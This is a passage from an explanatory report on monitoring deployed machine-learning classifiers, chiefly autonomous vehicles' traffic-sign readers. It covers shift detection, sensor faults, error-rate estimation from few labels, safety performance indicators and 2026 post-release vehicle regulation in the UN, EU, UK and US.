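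One remedy is to keep starting new bets. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) runs 50 bets at once and makes the alarm threshold 50 times higher to account for running so many. In the example, the threshold would be 1,000 dollars, and a new bet would reach it after about 55 images. The paper doesn't claim a proven guarantee for unlimited time, and it checks its false-alarm rate on simulated streams in which nothing changes.

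If the monitor adds every new image to its reference sample, images from after the change soon make each other look normal, as *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains. A fixed reference sample avoids this, but a small one gives inexact cut-offs. With 200 reference images, a cut-off meant to catch the most unusual 10% of ordinary images could easily catch 12%, and the bets would no longer be fair. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) corrects for this error with a penalty, which also makes the monitor slower to raise an alarm.

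All these calculations treat the images as independent. Thirty video frames of the same sign are nearly identical, so a monitor that counts them separately will report a trend when only one sign is odd. It should use one image per sign.

### Harmless changes and invisible ones

A detector can correctly flag a change that has nothing to do with safety. If green cars came into fashion, a classifier could distinguish this year's street scenes from last year's by colour alone, but a sign-recognition system would probably read the signs as well as before. Rabanser and colleagues found a real case in photographs of 100 objects. Their detectors flagged the new photographs, which showed the objects from the other side, but the image classifier was as accurate as before.

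Small changes can do more harm. Suppose a new type of sign makes up 0.5% of all signs and the sign reader gets every one wrong. Its error rate rises from 1.5% to 2%, an increase of a third. But the change can't move any KS statistic by more than about 0.005, and detecting a gap that small takes roughly 150,000 images in each sample, even without correcting for multiple tests.

To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the classifier most confidently classifies as new and checking the system's answers on those. This needs few labels and would quickly expose the new type of sign if the classifier picked it out. The check can warn of a problem but can't estimate the system's overall error rate, because the most unusual images don't represent the rest. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*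 (2021) describes a method that raises an alarm only if errors increase by more than a chosen amount, which requires labels for at least some recent cases.

No input monitor can detect a concept shift like the earlier switch to metric limits, because the images stay the same. For example, a country could lower the speed limit indicated by its town-entrance sign from 50 km/h to 30 without changing the sign. Traffic might then slow down, so a monitor that also recorded the speed of nearby cars could provide some evidence of the change, but reading the country's traffic law is more reliable.

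### A broken feed or a changed road

Equipment faults can also set off an alarm. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists 16 kinds of camera fault, seven in the camera itself and nine with outside causes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also covers calibration faults, software faults and combinations of faults.

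The effect of a fault depends on where it occurs. A dirty or damaged camera affects the car's own view of the road. *VALISENS* (2025) reports that an object detector's precision score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened. But if a new file format swaps red and blue only in the copies sent to the monitor, the archived speed-limit signs will have blue rings while the cars still read the real signs correctly.

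Mistaking a data-recording fault for a real change can make an accuracy estimate worse than assuming that nothing has changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. They estimated its current accuracy score with a method that assumes customers' behaviour has really changed. When it had, the estimate was off by 0.01. When a database fault had recorded active customers as inactive, the estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed. The study used tables rather than images, but the same confusion can arise with camera data.

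Leest and colleagues recommend recording how each piece of data was produced, including its age, the software version and whether anything was missing. They also compare it with other data that a fault couldn't have affected. For a fleet of cars, this suggests the following checks.

| Check | Points to a feed fault | Points to a change on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Which cars? | One camera, car model or software version | All cars that use the same roads |
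| Where? | Everywhere those cars go | Particular streets, towns or countries |
| When did it start? | At a software update or repair | With the weather, roadworks or a new law |
| Do other sensors agree? | Only the camera data changed | Other sensors or a second car show it too |
| What happens to old images? | They look different after passing through today's software | They look the same as before |

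The last check is the most useful for finding software faults. An engineer runs stored raw images through the current software and compares the result with the saved output. Any difference must come from the software, because the images are the same. This check doesn't detect a dirty lens, which an engineer can find by driving a second car past the same signs.

Some faults need simpler checks. A dead camera may send nothing, so the monitor should count the images it receives. A frozen camera is harder to notice because every frame looks like an ordinary street, but the same frame repeats while the car moves.

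Software updates can set off a monitor even if the feed and the roads are fine. In the connected-vehicle study, the change that all three detectors flagged was an update to a parking service. A monitor that uses a sign reader's own probabilities has the same weakness, since a new release of the reader may give different probabilities for the same photograph. After each release, engineers should run the reference images through the new version before comparing new images with them.

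## Estimating the present error rate from few fresh labels

Once a monitor shows that a fleet's cameras record much more rain than the original test included, an auditor needs to know how often the sign reader is wrong in the new conditions. Sometimes the auditor can estimate this from the old test results. Otherwise, someone has to label new images, and a few hundred can be enough if the auditor chooses them well.

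### Reweighting the old test

Suppose the sign reader misreads 1% of signs in clear images and 6% in rainy ones. If 10% of the test images were rainy, its test error rate was 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%. If 40% of images are rainy now, the same software has an error rate of 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.0%.

The general method gives each test image a weight for how much more common its kind has become:

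$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{now}}(x)}{P_{\text{test}}(x)} \qquad\qquad \text{error now} \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the system misread test image *i* and 0 if it didn't. A rainy image gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and a clear one 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. Waymo weights the human crash rate by district in the same way.

Weather is an easy case because the analyst can sort the images into two groups. When nobody has identified what changed, the weights can come from the classifier that tells old images from new ones. If it trained on equal numbers of both and gives an image a probability *p* of being new, the image's weight is *p*/(1 − *p*). A rainy image would get a probability of 0.8, so its weight would again be 0.8/0.2 = 4. The classifier's probabilities can be inaccurate for data as complicated as photographs, which makes the weights inaccurate too. As a compromise,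 Leest and colleagues mention calculating weights for a few groups of cases that matter for the model's errors.

Reweighting makes the test less precise because a few images now carry much of the total. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images are rainy and have weight 4, while the other 900 have weight 2/3. The effective sample size is then 1,000² / (100 × 16 + 900 × 4/9) = 500, so the 1,000 old images give about as precise an estimate as 500 new ones would.

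Even 500 is too high. The formula treats errors as equally variable in all images, but four fifths of the estimated 3.0% error rate comes from about six misread signs in the rain. Calculating the variance separately for each kind of weather shows that the old test is only as informative as about 310 fresh images, and the 95% interval for the error rate is 1.1% to 4.9%.

The method fails for conditions missing from the test. If snow now makes up 5% of images and the test had none, calculating the weight for snow would require dividing by zero. In practice, the software has no snowy images to weight, so it reports the error rate for other weather as if it covered all conditions. If that rate is 3%, the true overall rate could be anywhere from 2.85% to 7.85%, depending on the error rate in snow.

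Reweighting also fails after a concept shift such as the switch to metric limits. Every weight is then 1, so the estimate stays at 1.5% even if the system now gets every speed limit wrong.

### Estimates without labels

An analyst could also estimate the error rate from the sign reader's own probabilities. If its top probability averages 97%, the estimated error rate is 3%. This estimate may be too low or too high on unfamiliar images, because a neural network whose probabilities are accurate on familiar images is often overconfident or underconfident on unfamiliar ones.

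Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called Average Thresholded Confidence, which uses the probabilities more cautiously. For the sign reader, it would work like this:

1. Run the system on the labelled test images and record the probability of its top answer for each one.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of images below it equals the known error rate. If the system misread 15 of 1,000 signs, the threshold lies just above the 15th lowest probability, say 0.62.
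3. Run the system on new, unlabelled images. If 300 of 10,000 fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 3%.

The method assumes only that the number of uncertain answers still equals the number of wrong answers when conditions change, so the 15 least certain answers don't have to be the 15 wrong ones.

Another approach is to train two models on the same data with different random settings and use the share of new images on which they disagree as an estimate of the error rate. This requires twice as much training, and it misses errors where both models give the same wrong answer. For example, two sign readers that have never seen a new type of sign could both mistake it for the same old one.

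Garg and colleagues compared these methods on many collections of pictures and text. They used the true labels only to check the estimates. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Its results for the threshold method come from a version that uses all the probabilities, not just the highest.

| New images | Threshold | Two models | Average probability |
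|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, newly collected photographs | 0.8 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Satellite photographs | 2.7 | 5.7 | 12.8 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 4.2 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 11.4 | 23.5 | 26.1 |

The threshold method was clearly the best of the three, but its errors are large for a sign reader. A gap of 0.8 percentage points hardly matters for a classifier that is wrong a third of the time, but it is more than half of a 1.5% error rate. In the last row, which is the closest to a new type of sign, the estimate was off by 11 points.

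In a newer comparison, *ALSA* (2025), the more accurate method differed between two newly collected versions of a standard picture set, and someone without labels could not have known which to trust. The threshold method was off by 1.3 points on the first version and 4.6 on the second, while one of the paper's own methods was off by 2.8 and 0.6, respectively.

### Why images alone can't settle the question

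Garg and colleagues proved that no method can always estimate accuracy from old labelled data and new unlabelled data. An arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be worked out only if the data and the analyst's assumptions about how the data has changed leave only one possible current relationship between images and labels.

Suppose a camera sees only speed-limit signs, all either 30 or 80, and some are blurred. The system reads every clear sign correctly and classifies every blurred one as an 80.

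| Image | Share in the test | Share now |
|---|---|---|
| Clear 30 | 40% | 64% |
| Clear 80 | 30% | 12% |
| Blurred | 30% | 24% |

In the test, a third of the blurred signs were really 30s, so the error rate was 10%. The new images fit two explanations.

The cars may have moved to different roads where, as before, one in three blurred signs is a 30. In that case, called covariate shift, the error rate is now a third of 24%, or 8%.

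Or the authorities may have put up more 30 signs, raising their share of the images from 50% to 80%. In this case, called label shift, blur still affects 20% of 30 signs and 40% of 80 signs, as in the test. Blurred 30 signs now make up 0.8 × 20% = 16% of all images, and the system misreads every one.

The error rate has either fallen to 8% or risen to 16%, and the images are the same in both cases. Any method that uses only the images must give the same estimate for both, so it is wrong in at least one. Records of which signs the authorities installed would help an auditor choose between the explanations, as would labelling some of the blurred images.

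### Labelling a small sample

A small set of real photographs can reveal errors that don't show up with cleaner images. *SignRAG* (2025) describes a sign reader that looks up each photograph in a database of reference signs. It recognised about 82% of 181 regulatory signs photographed by a camera on a vehicle, roughly 13 percentage points less than in an ideal setting. The 95% interval runs from about 77% to 88%, so the sample is large enough to show that the system does worse on the road. But it covers 20 types of sign, with about nine photographs of each, which is too few to judge any one type. The researchers ran the test five times, but they used the same signs each time, so the repeats don't make up for the small number of photographs per type.

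For the rainy fleet, 300 randomly chosen images would estimate the 3% error rate to within about two points. An auditor can do better by dividing the images into groups, or strata, and sampling each one separately. With $W_h$ as the share of current images in group *h* and $\hat{e}_h$ as the error rate among the labelled images from that group, the overall estimate is

$$\hat{e} = \sum_h W_h \hat{e}_h$$

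The most efficient plan gives each group a number of labels proportional to $W_h\sqrt{e_h(1-e_h)}$, using a rough guess for each error rate $e_h$. Larger groups and groups with error rates nearer 50% therefore get more labels.

Dividing the images by weather improves precision only a little. The best split of 300 labels, 184 for rainy images and 116 for clear ones, is as precise as about 365 labels chosen at random. Dividing the images by the system's confidence may work better. Suppose the system has low confidence on 5% of images and is wrong on 40% of those, but wrong on only about 1% of the rest. Labelling 60 low-confidence images and 240 others is then as precise as labelling about 600 at random.

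The auditor must then apply the weights $W_h$. The unweighted error rate among those 300 labels would be nearly 9%, because low-confidence images make up a fifth of the sample but only a twentieth of what the cameras capture. If the system's confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes, the weighted estimate is less precise but still correct on average.

### Correcting a second model with the labels

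Stratified sampling uses the unlabelled images only to find the size of each group. In prediction-powered inference, a second model guesses the answer for every image, and the analyst uses a small labelled sample to correct the guesses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* from what survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

For the fleet, the second model could be a large, slow sign reader that runs in an office. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if it disagrees with the car's reading of image *x*, and 0 if it agrees. With *N* unlabelled images $\tilde{x}_i$ and *n* labelled ones $x_j$, the estimated error rate is

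$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(\tilde{x}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(e_j - g(x_j)\bigr)$$

The first term is the error rate according to the second model. The second term measures, on the labelled images, how far that model is off. The 95% interval is

$$\hat{e} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{e-g}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_g}{N}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the quantity in its subscript.

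Suppose the slow model disagrees with the car on 2.4% of 100,000 unlabelled images. People label another 500 images, chosen at random, and find that the car misread 16. The slow model had flagged 12 of those 16 and one image the car read correctly, for a total of 13. It therefore undercounted the car's errors by 3 in 500, or 0.6 percentage points. Adding this correction gives an estimated error rate of 2.4% + 0.6% = 3.0%.

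The interval runs from 2.1% to 3.9%. The 500 labels alone would have given 3.2%, with an interval from 1.7% to 4.7%, and matching the narrower interval would have taken about 1,500 labels. The improvement comes from the slow model's accuracy. It was wrong about only five of the 500 images, so there was little left for the labels to correct. (Five is also a small number to calculate a variance from, so a careful auditor would use one of the more conservative intervals that Angelopoulos and colleagues provide.)

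A bad second model doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make the interval wider than it would be with the labels alone. Multiplying *g* by a suitable weight *λ* in both terms prevents this. When *λ* is zero, the formula uses only the labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, and that a suitable *λ* makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the labels alone.

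The labelled images must be a random sample of current ones, not just the strangest. Old labels are also unsuitable because the second model may make different mistakes in new conditions.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference on six problems where the answers were already known. For one, they took 1.36 million galaxy photographs that volunteers had classified, hid most of the classifications and tried to show that more than 20% of the galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 449 labelled examples when using labels alone and 189 with prediction-powered inference. For deforestation, the numbers were 35 and 21. Across the six problems, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 60%. Treating the model's predictions as correct, without a labelled sample, gave an interval that missed the true value every time.

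The same idea can combine real driving with simulation. *Sim2Val* (2025) paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulated versions of the same scenes and added more simulated scenes. The resulting estimate of how close the car came to other vehicles was as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. The simulated distances tracked the real ones almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.995. This strongly supports using simulation to measure distances, but a simulator may be much worse at predicting which drives end in a rare crash, and it would then replace fewer real drives. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies prediction-powered inference to robots and also needs a small set of real trials with simulated counterparts.

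### Tracking the error rate continuously

An auditor who labels 50 new signs a day and checks the error rate daily has the same problem with false alarms as someone who monitors the inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using simulated data in which nothing changed. They set the false-alarm rate at 10%, but when they rechecked the usual limit as data arrived, the actual rate soon exceeded 10%.

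Their own method uses a lower limit $L_t$ on the average error rate since monitoring began. With high probability, this limit is valid at every look. They compare it with an upper limit $U_0$ on the error rate in the original test, plus a tolerance *ε* for increases too small to matter. The alarm goes off when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

The size of the original test therefore affects how soon the monitor can raise an alarm. If the test found 15 errors in 1,000 images, $U_0$ is about 2.3%, so even with no tolerance the monitor can't raise an alarm until the average error rate is clearly above 2.3%. If the test found 150 errors in 10,000 images, $U_0$ is about 1.7%.

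The fair bets described earlier, placed on misread signs instead of unusual images, give a sense of how many labels this takes. To test whether the error rate is still at most 1.5%, a monitor could double its money for each misread sign and lose about 1.5% of it for each correct one. If the true rate is 3%, $1 typically grows to $20 after about 510 labelled signs. If it is 6%, about 110 are enough. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay of a related method also gets shorter as the harm gets larger.

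Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on handwritten digits that they had blurred, shifted sideways or covered with zigzags. The monitor received 50 labelled pictures at a time and checked for a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only the shifted digits consistently set off the alarm, although people would find them the easiest to read. In a second experiment with foggy pictures, only the thickest fog consistently harmed accuracy. These results support the claim that the method ignores harmless changes. But a 10-point rise would be dangerous in a sign reader, and smaller rises take many more labels to detect.

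Averaging since the start also makes the monitor slow to notice late changes. Suppose the error rate is 1.5% for a year and then jumps to 4.5%, and the alarm sounds only when the average exceeds 2.5%. The average takes six months to reach that level, even with unlimited labels. As with the bets on unusual images, the remedy is to keep starting new tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting one at every step, but this weakens the guarantee. If each test has a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average wait for a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 steps. With daily steps, an auditor who wants that average to be at least 1,000 days would have to lower each test's chance to 0.1%.

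A second model can help a monitor detect rising error rates sooner. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, added prediction-powered inference to the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. At each step, their monitor received one labelled picture and 15 unlabelled ones, while the researchers gradually made the pictures noisier. The true error rate crossed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for one that used only labels, while one that used no labels never raised an alarm.

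The combined monitor therefore needed about 160 labels after the harmful change instead of 200, a useful but modest saving. This result also depends on the generous 25% chance of a false alarm that Zhang and colleagues allowed. At 5%, both monitors would have taken longer. In a second experiment, they monitored a language model that answered questions, and the choice of second model made a larger difference. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of the five second models and at step 450 with the strongest.

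An auditor can track errors without labels by accepting an assumption. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to predict where the first would make large errors, and tracked how often it predicted one. They tested this on data about house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health, leaving some groups out of the training data and then gradually bringing them back. The second model predicted errors poorly, explaining less than 30% of their variation, but it still caught 40% to 90% of the large ones, and usually no more than a quarter of its warnings were false.

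The limit on false alarms holds only if harmless cases that look risky don't become more common. That assumption may be reasonable when a known kind of difficult case becomes more frequent. The limit does not protect against a missed alarm when a sign changes its meaning.

### When labels arrive late

Late labels delay every alarm. At 50 labels a day, the 510 signs needed to detect a 3% error rate take about 10 days to collect. If people need three weeks to establish the correct answer for each sign, the alarm comes after about 31 days. The limit on false alarms still holds, but the cars drive for three more weeks with a faulty sign reader.

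In some fields, labels arrive too late for the monitor to be useful. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health model that slowly became less accurate. A monitor with instant labels detected the decline soon after it began. With labels delayed by months to years, which is realistic for mental-health outcomes, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended. Tests on the inputs also found no change in the most important features, so they would not have revealed the decline either.

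Delay can also bias the estimate. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that this happens if the model's decision or the correct answer affects which labels arrive, but that the estimate is only out of date if the delay has nothing to do with the model or the correct answer.

This could easily happen with traffic signs. Suppose a company's software takes one night to confirm the readings that match its map, and a person takes three weeks to check the rest. Out of 10,000 readings in a week, 9,400 match the map and are correct. Of the other 600, the map is out of date for 300 and the car misread 300. At the end of the week, the company has labels only for the 9,400 and calculates an error rate of zero. The rate is still zero two weeks later, and reaches 3% only when the last labels arrive.

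The company could wait until every reading from a given week has a label, which removes the bias but makes the estimate three weeks old. It could also take a small random sample of each day's readings and have people label them immediately, whether or not they match the map.

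## Monitoring duties and safety cases after release

An auditor who finds that a traffic-sign reader's error rate has doubled still has to show that the change matters for safety, and someone at the company has to act on it. A safety case can settle both points before release. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For each step of the argument, engineers can specify a measurement that would prove that step wrong.

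### Attaching live data to a safety case

UL 4600, a voluntary standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, sets out what the safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover and requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes such an indicator as a comparison between a measured quantity and a threshold, on which a particular claim in the safety case depends. Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of the standard, says that a breach of the threshold means the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. A count of hard braking therefore becomes a safety performance indicator only when someone specifies which claim it would disprove and at what level.

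Take an imaginary driverless-taxi fleet that drives 250,000 miles a week and meets two stop signs per mile.

| Part of the safety case | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Missed stop signs cause at most 0.1 injury crashes per million miles |
| Assumptions | The cars miss at most 1 stop sign in 100,000, and 1 miss in 200 ends in an injury crash |
| Indicator | Missed stop signs per week, out of about 500,000 |
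| Threshold | 12 or more in a week |
| Action | Check the recordings the same day; if the misses are real, go back to the previous software or avoid the affected junctions |

The claim follows from the assumptions. In a million miles, the cars meet two million stop signs and miss 20 of them. If one miss in 200 leads to an injury crash, those 20 misses lead to an average of 0.1 injury crashes.

If the cars miss 1 sign in 100,000, the company should expect five misses a week. Under a Poisson distribution, an alarm set at 12 misses a week would go off by chance in about 0.5% of weeks, or once every three and a half years. If the miss rate triples, the alarm has an 82% chance of going off in the first week. Injury crashes would reveal the problem far more slowly, because even at the tripled rate there would be only about one every 13 weeks.

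Counting missed stop signs is hard because a car that doesn't detect a sign doesn't record one. The company could check each car's speed at known stop signs, but its list will lack the newest ones. People could label random video, but a sample of 1,000 junctions would almost never include a miss. A second sign detector, run later on the stored video, could pick out junctions where the car may have missed a sign, and people could then check those.

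The other assumption, that one miss in 200 ends in an injury crash, can also go out of date. If the taxis expanded from quiet suburbs to busy junctions and the figure became one in 50, they would cause 0.4 injury crashes per million miles, four times the limit in the claim. The number of missed signs wouldn't change, so the alarm wouldn't go off. This assumption needs its own indicator, such as how often someone was crossing when a car missed a sign.

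The company also has to decide in advance what it will do if a threshold is crossed. When Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses, Waymo and the Austin school district disagreed about whether the cars should keep driving at school pick-up times. Agreeing on a threshold and a response before the first incident could have settled this.

### Who sets the threshold

Critics of this approach usually object that companies choose their own thresholds and rarely publish breaches. Suppose the imaginary company had set its alarm at 20 missed signs a week instead of 12. If the miss rate doubled, the alarm would take more than five years to go off, on average, instead of about three weeks. With either threshold, the company could truthfully say that it monitors missed stop signs and has had no breach.

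Defenders reply that no single number suits every vehicle. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman explains that companies need to address only the points that matter for their own product, and that the lists are long so that nobody overlooks one. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, adds that nobody could design a vehicle from the standard, but that it forces a company to structure its safety argument. A delivery robot at walking pace and a taxi on a freeway need different limits, and an assessor who reads the safety case can challenge a limit that is too lax.

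This answers the first half of the criticism well but doesn't address the second, because outsiders seldom see the safety case, the assessor's objections or the breaches. A company could publish its indicators, thresholds and breach dates without revealing how its software works.

Data could also make the choice of threshold less arbitrary. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on indicators that warn of crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rule-making. The researchers used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study of everyday driving. When a randomly chosen crash is compared with a random stretch of normal driving, ranking them by distance to the vehicle ahead correctly rates the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. Ranking them by the time left before a collision at current speeds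 does so 83% of the time. These results come from human drivers. A driverless car that reacts faster might follow more closely at the same risk, so its threshold should come from its own data.

Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, prefers fixed requirements. He told Bloomberg that the agency wants tests of "behavioral competencies" so that manufacturers know for certain whether a vehicle complies, as Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. Such tests would stop companies from choosing an easy threshold. But a vehicle that passed in 2027 could fail the same test after a software update in 2028, so it would need to be tested again.

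### What the law requires after release

| Rule | Status at the end of 2026 | Evidence required after release |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | Continuous monitoring and reports of serious occurrences |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 | Safety management and reports of occurrences |
| EU AI Act | In force, but leaves cars to vehicle law | None directly |
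| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with detailed regulations still to come | Information for regulators, who must monitor performance |
| US federal rules | No safety rule specific to automated driving | Crash reports under the Standing General Order |
| US SELF DRIVE Act | A bill in Congress | Would require a safety case for each version, plus crash and mileage data |

#### The United Nations regulation

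In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two closely related texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first worldwide framework for driving systems from Level 3 upwards (at Level 3, a person must still take over when asked). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of Regulation No. 185 on July 30, which gave them six months to object. It takes effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Each country, including the United States, decides how much of the technical regulation to put into national law, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

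The UN texts come closest of all these rules to requiring current evidence. They rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and reporting in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must monitor performance continuously after release. The texts also bar systems that modify themselves by learning on the road, which helps auditors because any software change has to arrive in a release they can identify and date.

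Manufacturers have to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Reporting is either short-term or periodic, and an annex lists which occurrences fall under each.

Governments were still arguing about the definitions in 2026. China wanted to delete "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because some collisions are unavoidable or caused by other road users (GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal). That is reasonable for deciding whether a manufacturer broke the rules, but a crash rate should include every collision, whoever was at fault. A manufacturer's own view of fault is a poor basis for choosing which collisions to count.

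The UK complained in October that the definition of a critical occurrence was logically inconsistent and that some reporting thresholds clashed with their categories. Delta-v, the sudden change in a vehicle's speed during a crash, can trigger a report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a proposal to let manufacturers of buses and heavier trucks set their own delta-v trigger. Two truck makers with identical crashes could then report different numbers of critical occurrences. The European Commission has since proposed objective criteria and delta-v thresholds for every category of vehicle, which would largely fix this.

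The public may see little of the results. The Commission's October proposals also include confidentiality rules for sharing the data, and the UK thought the existing ones were too narrow. So far, these talks have produced nothing comparable to NHTSA's downloadable crash file.

In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) raises a more basic objection to the car industry's definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. He argues that meeting this definition means only that a car isn't dangerous enough to recall, much as food that isn't poisonous may still be inedible. The UN texts use the same phrase, but they also require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is stricter than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, and harder to check because nobody has a crash rate for competent and careful drivers.

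#### European type approval and the AI Act

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows manufacturers to get approval for driverless vehicles in the EU. It requires them to manage safety throughout a vehicle's life and to report safety occurrences to the authorities, who therefore keep receiving evidence after approval. But outsiders can't use the reports to test a company's claim, because the reports go to officials.

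The scheme initially limited registrations to 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited registrations possible for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

Approval of a parking system depends heavily on staged tests, such as stopping for a small object just behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The operator's manual must also include a process for assessing planned changes to the operating domain. If a garage owner wants to move a ramp, someone must first check whether the system will still work safely with the new layout. Rules rarely address outdated safety claims this directly, but this one covers only planned changes. Monitoring has to detect unplanned ones, such as a failed light or a puddle on the ramp.

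The EU AI Act doesn't directly fill the remaining gaps, because it leaves cars to vehicle law. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release and to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, but it exempts systems covered by the EU's type-approval regulations from these and nearly all its other direct duties. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping and accuracy. The duties to monitor and report are in a separate part of the Act, so the Commission doesn't have to copy them. In practice, a driverless car's monitoring duties come from type approval, and a sign reader's come from the speed-assistance rules, which require 14 years of upkeep.

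#### The UK Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a general duty to monitor automated vehicles and another to deal with incidents that may call for regulatory action. It makes it an offence to withhold information relevant to vehicle safety or to give false information of that kind, and the offence is aggravated if someone dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers can be personally liable. Regulators can also issue compliance notices, order redress and impose fines.

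The UK offence could be a powerful check on outdated safety claims. Suppose a company tells the regulator that its cars miss 1 stop sign in 100,000, but its own indicator later shows 3 in 100,000. If the law requires the company to report the new figure, withholding it could be a crime. In the United States, penalties are mainly for failing to file crash reports. However, the UK offence concerns what regulators are told and does not give the public a right to see the data.

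Most of the system was not yet working at the end of 2026. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* puts the necessary regulations in the second half of 2027. A later call for evidence included questions about data collection, incident investigation and regulation of vehicles in use, according to DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that responded to it, so the government was still working out what companies must send and how fast.

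The UK government was also still writing the standard for judging automated vehicles. A consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The aim is for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government will use the principles to decide whether to authorise a vehicle and says in *Automated vehicles* that it may also use them for monitoring afterwards. If it does, vehicles would have to meet the same standard years into service as on the first day.

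#### The United States

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) noted in May that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. A company that has filed its crash reports has no further federal duty to show that its published safety record still holds, so NHTSA has to notice for itself if it doesn't.

NHTSA's plans for 2026 were mostly to remove obstacles. In June it proposed letting driverless cars omit brake pedals and withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles (Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). In October it proposed new lighting rules. It is also updating its voluntary guidance for companies, which may include chapters on safety cases and monitoring after release. Comments are open until July 31, 2027.

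The US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, has asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing, as Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would partly meet that request. It would require a safety case for each version of a driving system before sale, with a final rule due by September 30, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. It would also set up a national repository for crash and mileage reports, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. These provisions would address two weaknesses of the present data, which pool different versions of a system and lack mileage.

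The bill also has weaknesses. A draft discussed in January would let manufacturers certify their own safety cases, according to Smart Cities Dive. A safety case written before sale also reflects only the evidence available when the manufacturer certified it, unless the eventual rule requires companies to update it when an indicator crosses its threshold. Brooks (2026), testifying for the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, objected that the bill excludes Level 2 systems, including Tesla's supervised driving.

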